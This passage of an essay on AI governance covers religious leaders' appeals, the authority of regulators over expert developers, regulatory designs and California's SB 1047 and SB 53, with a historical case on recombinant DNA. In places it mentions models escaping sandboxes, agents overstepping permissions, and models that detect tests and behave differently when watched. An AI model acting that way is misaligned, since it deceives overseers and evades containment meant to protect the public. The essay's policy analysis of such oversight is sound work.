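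Suppose a senator supports demand B because her pastor told her that God wants us to protect our neighbours. On Rawls's view she owes other citizens a public reason as well, and she can easily give one: an escaped model may break into their computers whatever their religion. She would struggle to find a public reason for banning companion chatbots as idols. Evidence that they drive people to self-harm would count, but it would support banning only the chatbots that do so.

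Jürgen Habermas worried that Rawls asks too much of religious citizens, some of whom can't separate their political reasons from their faith. In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), he proposed that people may use purely religious language in public debate, but that somebody has to translate their reasons into secular terms before parliaments, courts and agencies act on them. Secular citizens should help with the translation, because a religious text may contain an insight they lack. His best-known example is the belief that God made human beings in his image, which philosophers translated into the equal dignity of every person, so Leo's defence of human dignity needs little further translation.

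Nicholas Wolterstorff rejected the demand that religious people translate their reasons into secular ones. He argued in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997) that many of them believe they ought to base their decisions about justice on their religious convictions, so a rule requiring them to rely on something else isn't neutral towards them. Not everyone shares secular reasons either, so if a utilitarian may vote for a safety law because it maximises happiness, a Baptist should be free to vote for it because of the Sermon on the Mount. Wolterstorff still expected both to argue civilly, obey the law and aim at justice for all.

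A developer could object that Wolterstorff's position would let the government fine developers for reasons they cannot accept. Wolterstorff could answer that voters often lose to majorities whose reasons they reject. They do, but a fine for breaking a safety rule is easier to accept, and probably easier to enforce, if the company can see what the rule is for. Habermas's position seems the most practical, since someone has to translate concern for one's neighbour into specific rules, such as one about sandboxes, anyway.

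This dispute is mostly about coercion, so it has little bearing on moral appeals. Rawls placed churches in what he called the "background culture", where his restriction doesn't apply. Leo can therefore quote scripture to developers without breaking even Rawls's rule, though doing so may put engineers off.

### The evangelical letter to Trump

Clergy wrote to the president about genetic engineering in 1980, and in May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter about AI. Time reports that they wanted powerful AI tools to cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked Trump to consider convening an ethical council.

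Samuel Rodriguez and Moore had an unusually good chance of reaching Trump, since Rodriguez spoke at his first inauguration and Moore served on his evangelical board during his first campaign. They wrote that Trump was the world's leader "by Divine Providence", which may have pleased him but gives a sceptic no reason to support a council. Their main demand doesn't depend on that claim, because anyone can see why it might be a mistake to build a machine that nobody knows how to control.

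The letter is weaker where the two should have been strongest. They wrote that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which work is no longer necessary, but Genesis presents hard labour as a punishment. They also insisted that the United States must win the AI race, though not at any cost. In the quoted passages they don't say what sacrifices would be too great, so a developer who wanted to comply would have to guess when to stop.

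Representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, shared the letter with journalists. This doesn't weaken the letter's argument. But if Moore and Samuel Rodriguez got their facts about AI from the institute, Goldman's formula implies that a reader who already knows its views should count their factual claims as repetition. The letter is better evidence that some conservative Christians whom Trump listens to are worried.

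### The Faith-AI Covenant

In the spring of 2026, religious leaders from several faiths met Anthropic and OpenAI in New York for the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the meeting and plans others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* quotes the organisers as hoping to embed "critical principles" in AI systems. Joanna Shields, a partner in the project and former Google and Facebook executive, wants the faiths to agree on norms that companies will follow.

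Joseph Potasnik, an Orthodox rabbi, told the meeting that God forbade Adam and Eve to eat from the tree of knowledge because knowledge without guardrails can be very dangerous. Developers would agree, but they would still need to know which guardrails to build. Zohar Atkins, a rabbi and philosopher who is building a chatbot for Jewish texts, is more specific. He says most chatbots flatter their users, and that a "Talmudic AI" might instead respond with a counterargument or several points of view. A developer with no beliefs about the Talmud could build that and test whether it helps people think.

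Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that such meetings are at best a distraction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said they might distract from the question of whether companies should build AI systems at all, because people discuss only how to make the systems good. A rabbi can raise that question as easily as anyone, so the meetings don't have to leave it out. But Shields defends the project partly by saying that regulation can't keep up, and companies would welcome the suggestion that voluntary norms are the alternative.

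Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute thinks the meetings are partly public relations, but that some people at the companies are asking earnest questions. He is probably right on both counts. Participants tend to vouch for the earnestness. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings, and in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) she compares the company's culture to that of a good college campus. David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Judaism and technology, arrived at another quite sceptical and left hopeful. Sullivan and Kalman saw more than the critics did, but Anthropic had invited them. Kalman also couldn't reveal much because the participants had promised privacy, so nobody else can check whether their optimism is justified.

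The complaint about favouritism comes from the anthropologist Webb Keane, who argues that companies treat religion as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. That approach suits Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which have central scriptures, much better than it suits faiths built around ritual or relationships. Anthropic says it has met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and Jewish Insider lists Confucian, Sikh, Taoist and African indigenous guests. Keane's objection still applies, because a company can invite people from many faiths and still ask them all for rules. Diana Gerson, a rabbi who attended the New York roundtable, acknowledges that religious communities have different priorities.

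Disagreement between faiths also causes a problem that better invitations can't solve. Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Suppose a user confesses a crime to a chatbot, and a company asks three religious groups whether the chatbot must keep it secret. Each group answers consistently:

| Group | Must people keep what they hear in confidence? | Is talk with a chatbot in confidence? | Must the chatbot keep the secret? |
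|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining judgements that meets a few reasonable-looking conditions can always avoid such results. The company therefore has to choose whether to follow the groups' premises or their conclusions, and the groups can't make that choice for it by voting. Leo's complaint about a morality determined by a few applies to whoever makes the choice.

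All of this concerns a chatbot's values. The press accounts of the meetings barely mention testing or containment, although Anthropic's badly configured hacking tests date from the same spring. A company can give its model good values and still run it in an insecure sandbox. Religious leaders who meet with a developer could also ask who checks the sandbox, since they need no theology and very little computer science to do so.

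## What entitles a regulator to bind developers who know more than it does?

A developer can decline to tell a rabbi who checks its sandbox, but a legislature can require an answer and fine the developer for refusing, even if most legislators don't know what a sandbox is. Developers may reasonably find this odd, since the people who understand a machine usually decide how to run it.

### Should those who know best rule?

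Plato wanted cities to work that way too. In the *Republic* he compares democracy to a ship on which the sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned to navigate, and they dismiss the one man who has as a useless stargazer. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) gives a modern version of the argument:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
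4. So that elite should rule.

A developer can easily adapt this argument to say that whether a training run is safe has a true answer, that developers are the people most likely to know it, and that developers should therefore decide whether the run goes ahead.

Dahl (1985), an American political scientist, called rule by such an elite *guardianship* in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile. He found the idea in Plato, Confucius and Lenin, and tested it on nuclear weapons because he thought hardly any other policy offered a stronger case for it. A guardian would need technical knowledge, moral knowledge of what is good for the public, and the will to pursue it. Nuclear strategists had plenty of technical knowledge, but Dahl saw no reason to think they were unusually good at moral judgement, and he suspected that their specialism might even dull it.

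His best example is the attitude people take to risk. Two strategists may agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do, because one hopes for the best result and the other wants above all to avoid the worst. Neither can learn from studying missiles which attitude to take on behalf of a whole country. Similarly, two engineers may agree that a sandbox has a 1 per cent chance of failing but disagree about whether to accept that risk, and their technical knowledge can't settle the question.

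Dahl's doubts are mostly about premise 2. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, attributes three arguments to Dahl: that the people are no less competent in moral matters than any elite, that no elite will act on what it knows unless the people control it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three and concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. He is surely right that some people judge risks better than others, but someone has to choose them. At the moment, investors and company boards choose who judges the risks of AI.

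The philosopher David Estlund attacks premise 3 instead. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them any right to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Anna Mohr's surgeon committed battery by operating on her left ear without her consent, even though he knew more about the ear than she did.

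Estlund thinks that people who hold power need a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. He doesn't count objections that rest on, say, a belief in racial supremacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to a proposal to give economists extra votes. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, given the history of such claims, and he thinks that doubt is enough to defeat the proposal. Reasonable people could also doubt that a company's staff are the right judges of how much danger the company may impose. Regulators would commit the same fallacy if they claimed a right to rule because their engineers were brilliant.

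Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. He points out that if only fairness mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, which give everyone the same chance of a good result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because trials do better than chance at convicting the guilty and all reasonable people can see this. A safety law could bind a developer in the same way, even if the developer correctly thinks it is a mistake. But developers have a fair complaint if a legislature passes a technical rule without hearing any evidence, because it has then acted like a jury that votes before the trial.

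*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a clever reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan agrees that knowing more doesn't make anybody boss. He claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be boss either, so a country may take political power away from them. A developer can use this argument to object to being ruled by people who can't follow the subject, without claiming a right to rule anyone.

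Brennan's argument is better than Plato's, but a developer who releases a risky model also exercises power over other people, and may be incompetent to judge what those people should have to bear. If Brennan's principle disqualifies both the developer and the legislature, someone still has to decide about the release. The principle better supports giving regulators competent staff than having no regulators.

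### Obeying someone who knows less

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical, or epistemic, authority from practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, as a speed limit does. Developers have far more theoretical authority than any legislature, and the dispute is over whether a legislature needs theoretical authority to have practical authority.

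On Joseph Raz's account, expertise sometimes exempts a person from a government's authority on that subject. *The Problem of Authority* asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's usual answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that obeying helps the person act on reasons he already has. Authority of this kind can vary by person and subject. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, though he may be subject to it on other matters. Likewise, an engineer who has spent years on reinforcement learning might owe no obedience to a rule about reward functions written by people with no experience of them.

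But Raz's test depends on what people would do, and knowing more doesn't guarantee acting better. Suppose a developer's engineers recognise 90 per cent of unsound sandboxes, but when a launch is close their managers run the test anyway half the time. The company then stops only 45 per cent of the dangerous tests. An outside inspector who recognises 60 per cent, and has no launch to worry about, stops 60 per cent, so the company would do better by obeying the inspector, even though the inspector knows less.

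It does better still if it keeps looking for faults itself, since the inspector's approval doesn't oblige it to run a test. If the two make their mistakes independently, the share of dangerous tests that go ahead is

$$(1 - 0.45) \times (1 - 0.60) = 0.22$$

and together they stop 78 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the sound tests that an inspector would stop by mistake. An inspector who stopped nearly everything would fail Raz's test too.

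A regulator can also help with the race between companies while knowing very little. For example, Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait before a new model helps build the next one. A senator may have no idea whether 60 days is better than 75, but by making every company wait equally long, Congress can still help them do what some already say they have reason to do.

*Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) sets out Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz's account gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. You might retire richer if a shrewd neighbour chose all your investments, but she would have no right to demand that you obey her. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the account can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also concludes that Raz's test is the wrong one for democracies.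 On a strict reading of that test, a parliament would lose its authority over AI as soon as a panel of engineers could make slightly better rules.

### An equal say

Thomas Christiano gives a democratic answer in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone tends to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves. If one group settles these disagreements alone, the rules everyone lives by will reflect that group's blind spots. Christiano concludes that a society publicly treats its members as equals only if each has an equal say. Someone who ignores a democratic law because he thinks he knows better puts his own judgement above everyone else's.

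On this view, a regulator gets its authority from the voters, through the legislature that created it, and doesn't need to know more about sandboxes than OpenAI does. But a majority can't use its equal say to take away a minority's vote or basic liberties, because that would destroy the equality that gave the majority its authority.

In his later work, Christiano proposes that citizens choose a society's aims and that experts and officials work out the means, so he doesn't want voters to design graders either. In practice, then, he and Raz often agree that a law is well justified when it sets an aim, such as how much risk strangers should have to bear, and less so when it dictates a method.

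Raz's and Christiano's views differ on whether a developer must follow a bad method that has already become law. On Raz's view, an expert developer may have no duty to follow it, while on Christiano's, the developer should normally follow it and argue for its repeal. Christiano's view seems safer here, because Raz's would let each of several rival companies decide whether it is expert enough to be exempt, and all of them would probably decide that they are. But if a mandated method made a test more dangerous to other people, the developer should cancel the test, which would protect the public without breaking the law.

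Giving Californians an equal say still leaves out people elsewhere whom a Californian model might harm, so Christiano's argument applies better to the companies a state binds than to all the people the state claims to protect.

### What a regulator can't see

Even a regulator with every right to make rules knows less about a developer's systems than the developer does, a problem called *information asymmetry*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that expertise is concentrated in the companies, that they learn about their systems before anyone else, and that some of their knowledge is tacit. For example, an engineer may sense that a training run has gone wrong before she can say why, and a law requiring her company to share its documents won't give the regulator that knowledge.

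In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) shows why disclosure helps with only part of the problem. He starts with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, which does hardly better than untrained volunteers. Outsiders can't inspect it, mainly because its maker treats the method as a trade secret, and a court order would fix that. Frontier models are harder because some detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A regulator could have all of such a model's weights and training logs and still not know what it does when it doesn't detect a test.

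Some of what people call information asymmetry is ignorance that regulators and developers share. A disclosure law can expose secrets, and a government can hire people who understand technical documents, but neither measure reveals a fact that nobody has discovered. Until someone discovers it, the law has to assign the risk to someone.

### Four ways to write a rule

A legislature can *prescribe methods*. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of aviation software, whose makers can satisfy American regulators by following the tests in a detailed industry standard. A company knows what it has to do, and an inspector can check whether it did. But legislators may choose a poor method, or a good one may go out of date, and a developer that has followed the prescribed method has no legal reason to do more.

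A regulator can require outcomes and leave the method open. Under Canada's toy regulations, a doll fails if its fabric, held at an angle of 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. An inspector can run this test without knowing how to make dolls. Nobody has such a test for a "fair" or "robust" AI system, and if the regulator can measure an outcome only afterwards, it is too late to prevent the worst accidents.

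It can demand a *safety case*, in which the developer chooses its own methods and has to persuade a reviewer that they are good enough. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. This approach spread through dangerous industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had made people doubt that following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches one for a model, with the objective of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. Nobody could show that by testing alone. By the same rule of thumb as for an agent's clean tests, it would take

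$$n = \frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30{,}000{,}000$$

years of operation without such an event. The developer has to argue in some other way, for example that the model isn't capable of causing that much harm even if it tries.

Safety cases give the work of showing that a system is safe to the people who know the most about it, but reviewing one takes expert judgement. A weak case may pass because the reviewer missed a flaw. A regulator that no longer has to work out good practice for itself may also learn less. There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

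Finally, a government can *license private regulators*. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this because they see two deficits in current AI governance. The *technical deficit* is that laws require things like fairness without specifying what a system has to do. Governments hope that industry standards bodies will fill in the detail, but this creates a *democratic deficit*, because company engineers then make political choices without answering to voters. Leaving standards to engineers didn't matter much for steam boilers, because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree widely about what counts as discrimination.

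In their scheme, elected governments set the outcomes and license private companies that can show they achieve those outcomes. Every developer has to buy regulation from one of these companies. The companies compete on cost and efficiency, while the government audits their results and can revoke their licences. To reduce the danger of biological weapons, for instance, a government might require each frontier developer to hire a licensed red-teaming company, and a panel of experts would decide which companies are good enough.

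Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risks of private regulation. Credit rating agencies, which also sold their ratings to the firms they rated, failed badly before the financial crisis of 2008. American aviation officials supervised Boeing's safety work too loosely before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark hope a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Five regulators would have about one client each, and would be reluctant to upset it. Hadfield and Clark say that competition may fail where there are only two or three developers. Their scheme looks more promising for the thousands of businesses that use AI than for the few that build the most capable models.

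The three sample demands come out differently under each design.

| Design | Demand A: show that the model stays within its permission | Demand B: check containment before a risky test | Demand C: keep graders away from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed methods | Run a fixed list of tests | An inspector works through an official list of sandbox features | No automated grader may read the reasoning in training |
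| Required outcomes | Oversteps stay below a stated rate | Nothing escapes, with a fine if it does | A monitor still catches a stated share of planted misbehaviour |
| Safety case | The developer argues that oversteps are rare and mild enough | An outside reviewer must accept the argument for the sandbox first | The developer argues that the reasoning is still good evidence |
| Licensed regulators | A licensed company devises and runs the tests | A licensed company approves the sandbox | A licensed company inspects the training logs |

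Demand A works well as a required outcome, because the public can help decide the acceptable rate and developers can decide how to reach it. The rate has to depend on the damage, so that opening the wrong file doesn't count the same as emptying a bank account. Developers would then have to explain in a safety case why their tests resemble real use.

An outcome rule nearly defeats the purpose of demand B, which is to have somebody look before the escape happens. A fine afterwards may still make developers more careful. A safety case with an outside reviewer fits demand B best, and a short official list could catch crude mistakes, such as an internet connection accidentally left on.

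Demand C already prescribes a method, and it is a fairly good one because an inspector could check compliance in the logs without understanding much of the theory. The law would have to say what happens after a grading accident like Anthropic's. It should probably require the company to report the error and recheck its monitors, because a heavy fine for every error would discourage companies from looking for them. Demand C's ban would also become pointless if developers switched to models that don't reason in readable text. A rule about how much a monitor catches would still apply to those models, but it depends on a measure that developers know how to improve and perhaps how to game.

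### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over \$100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as a cyberattack that does \$500 million of damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

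Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill, saying that many in Congress considered it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Pelosi has never trained a model either, and her statement relied partly on the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, supported the bill. Like Goldman's novice, Pelosi had to choose between experts, and her choice did not show that the bill's supporters were ill informed.

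The charge doesn't fit most of SB 1047, which mainly told developers what to prevent and let them decide how. It fits the bill's training-cost threshold better. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, he objected that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He was right that training cost is a poor measure of danger, but a company can work it out before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the danger itself. Wiener could have known all this and still chosen the threshold as the best one available.

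Newsom's veto was as much a part of the democratic procedure as the legislature's vote, so he usurped nobody's authority. He then asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice. Their 2025 report favoured public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, similar to the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. On Estlund's jury model this was an improvement, since the legislature heard more evidence before it decided. The new law also requires much less of developers, with no general duty of reasonable care and no compulsory audit. It is hard to tell how much of that came from the evidence and how much from the companies' opposition.

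### What the laws fix and what they leave open

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is one of three major sets of rules for frontier developers in the United States and Europe. The table compares all three with the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Rules | What they fix | What they leave to developers | Position in December 2026 |
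|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Which risks are acceptable and how to test for them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident and a state office to oversee them | Much the same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Most of the technical detail | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
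| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Whether to comply | Voluntary |

None of these imposes demand A, B or C, but SB 53 can make them binding indirectly, by turning a developer's own promises into legal duties. If a large developer's published framework says that outsiders will check its sandboxes, California's attorney general can sue if they don't. The state needs very little technical knowledge to enforce such a promise, but the developer decides how much to promise. The law also lets a company drop a promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

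SB 53 caps fines at \$1 million per violation. That won't deter a company that expects to gain \$1 billion by releasing a model three months early, though the publicity might. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of \$20 billion could be fined \$600 million.

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have required an outcome, similar to demand A. The governor and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53 and removed the prohibition.

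The EU goes furthest towards closing the information gap. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to writing a report that justifies why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, which is in effect a safety case. Hadfield and Clark complain that the act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, so the Commission has to make that political choice while it reviews the reports.

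Two Californian bills from 2025 would bring in private regulators. As introduced, SB 813 had the attorney general designate private organisations that could certify AI developers as safe, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy regulation, whereas certification under SB 813 was voluntary, with the legal defence as an incentive. That defence could be too generous, because it would make it harder for victims to sue in the very cases where the certifier had missed something. AB 1405 more modestly proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help outsiders find out which auditors are vouching for which developers.

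### A government that hires its own testers

A state can acquire expertise of its own. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to Hadfield and Clark, the government founded it in the belief that states have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". The institute hired researchers from the leading laboratories, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

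Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees will ever build the best tools for overseeing AI, since governments are bad at taking risks on new technology. The institute is some evidence against this view, because it built and gave away Inspect, a program for testing models that researchers outside government also use. But Hadfield and Clark could answer that a few hundred civil servants can't keep up with companies that spend billions.

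The institute sees unreleased models only when developers let it and can't order anyone to delay a release, so it isn't a regulator. Labour ministers said in 2024 that they wanted to put it on a statutory footing. A legal right of access would matter most when a developer has something to hide, because a voluntary arrangement is most likely to fail then.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example of a regulator with both expertise and power. Rost reports that by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. He rates its accountability as strong because it publishes summaries of its decisions and can withdraw a product. However, most of these devices do one narrow task, and the agency had not yet authorised any that use generative AI. Its record therefore shows that officials can learn to judge AI systems,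 but it doesn't show that they could judge a frontier model.

Hiring experts from AI laboratories can also bring the industry's habits into the regulator. A state regulator should probably hire some people from aviation or medicine as well, and have the former laboratory staff explain the AI systems to them.

### Could safety powers become censorship?

When Pope Leo called for more regulation, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, cited Orwell's *1984* in a reply carried by The Spokesman-Review. If governments gain sweeping power over AI in the name of safety, he asked, "how do we prevent it from being used to censor, surveil and control citizens"?

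China's rules for generative AI show that a well-designed rule can serve good or bad ends. Hadfield and Clark describe rules there that require generative AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". A technical standard tells developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and to make sure that it refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample. The standard is quite well designed, because it sets a measurable outcome that an inspector can check without knowing how the model works. A government could use the same design to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas or from discussing a massacre.

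So the answer to Sacks has to come from limits on what a rule covers, not from how it is designed. A power to inspect sandboxes before dangerous tests doesn't let officials see what citizens write or control what they read, and neither does a ban on letting graders read a model's reasoning in training. Demand A needs more care, because an official who wants to know how often an agent oversteps in real use might ask for customers' files and conversations. A law should restrict him to test tasks and anonymous counts unless he has a warrant. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a general power to make AI "safe", which could cover almost any sentence a model produces, but much weaker against a narrow power over containment.

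Denying the government such powers would still leave companies deciding what their models will discuss and holding records of what their users asked. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that this is a kind of government that the public hasn't authorised, and that fair internal procedures can't make up for that. Sacks could fairly reply that OpenAI can't send anyone to prison. But a government that wants a company's data, or a chatbot more favourable to it, can also press the company in private, particularly if the company depends on it for contracts and permits. A written law that lists what officials may demand, and lets a court hear complaints, protects citizens against that pressure better than an informal understanding does.

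The White House accord is close to an informal understanding. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it all. These are sensible measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a promise does give a company a moral reason to keep it, but the public gets very little beyond that. Congress didn't vote on the accord, so it lacks the authority that Christiano says comes from an equal say. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, says that holding someone to account takes information, a chance to demand explanations, and the power to impose consequences. An external auditor may supply the information and perhaps some chance to demand explanations, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company from, for example, dismissing its auditor a week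 before a bad report.

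## How did outside rules for scientists turn out in the past?

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to know how well they work. But outsiders have been making demands of other scientists for decades, and enough time has passed to judge how some of those disputes turned out.

### Laypeople judge genetic research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different species, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Nobody knew whether it might turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. Leading researchers therefore put off some experiments in 1974 and met the next year at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on that meeting. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure.

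Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by critics of the research, reports that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also set up a citizens' board to study the danger and later extended the moratorium.

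The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the board's members. He told the council in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had left out biologists because they disagreed about the hazards and he would struggle to find one without a fixed view. He had also decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He chose a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a public health nurse and several others. Most accounts list eight members, but some list seven or nine. Cambridge Day says that none of them had any experience of biology research, though one was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

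The members met twice a week through the autumn. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They could also hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for their laboratory plans.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. Vellucci proposed a total ban instead. When that failed, he joined the other councillors in a unanimous vote for the board's recommendations, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. The new rules included these:

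- P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- A city committee would oversee the universities' own biohazard committees.
- Those committees had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine.
- Nobody could do P4 research in the city.

The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, said the rule about the weakened strain came from a study at the University of Michigan and added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule was stricter than necessary. But both Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's work.

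Other scientists were less pleased. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, then a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay at seven months. The city's health commissioner was unsympathetic, writing that if scientists had no safe organism for an experiment, that seemed like a motivation to create one.

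It is hard to say whether the local rules made anyone safer, because recombinant DNA caused no known outbreak even in towns that relied on the NIH guidelines alone. The NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. Leber (2025) notes in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* that Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 experiments, because by the time it was ready, the experiments no longer required that level of containment. Leber also argues that historians have turned the Cambridge controversy into a myth. In his view, the board lacked the expertise to assess the risks, and the public debate mostly repeated one that scientists were already having.

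That criticism is partly right, since the board mainly chose among precautions that experts had proposed. But choosing among experts' proposals is a sensible job for laypeople, and Meselson and Wald thought the board had done it well. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, makes a more worrying criticism. He says the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The board carefully answered the question Sullivan had asked, which was about laboratory safety and accidents.

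*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how biotechnology companies came to prefer Cambridge because its rules were settled. One company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question the plan, the city considered a ban, and the company gave up on the site. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed rules of their own.

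### Clergy and "playing God"

On 16 June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. Four days later the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference wrote to President Carter. They warned that genetic engineering would tempt people who wanted to play God more than ever before. They asked who would decide what was good for humanity once scientists could redesign living things, and wanted the government to consult a broad range of people.

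The three men and women who signed ran religious organisations and were not geneticists. They didn't prescribe any laboratory practice, and their letter needed little more than the knowledge that the technique existed, that companies could now own its products, and that nobody was clearly in charge of it. (The Catholic bishops were far more specific about nuclear weapons in 1983.)

A presidential commission on medical ethics took up their concern and published its report, *Splicing Life*, in 1982. The commission began by asking the three organisations what was specifically theological about the worry. The theologians who replied didn't think that God had reserved genes for himself. In their view people may use their creative powers, and the new genetics raised questions about using them responsibly. The commission then considered what else "playing God" might mean:

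1. *Interfering with nature.* Farming and medicine do this too, so it can't be what makes genetic engineering wrong.
2. *Crossing the boundaries between species.* Breeders had done so long before, when they crossed horses with donkeys to get mules. The commission was more troubled by the idea of a creature that was partly human, because people wouldn't know what they owed to it.
3. *Using great power without knowing the consequences.* The commission kept this concern.

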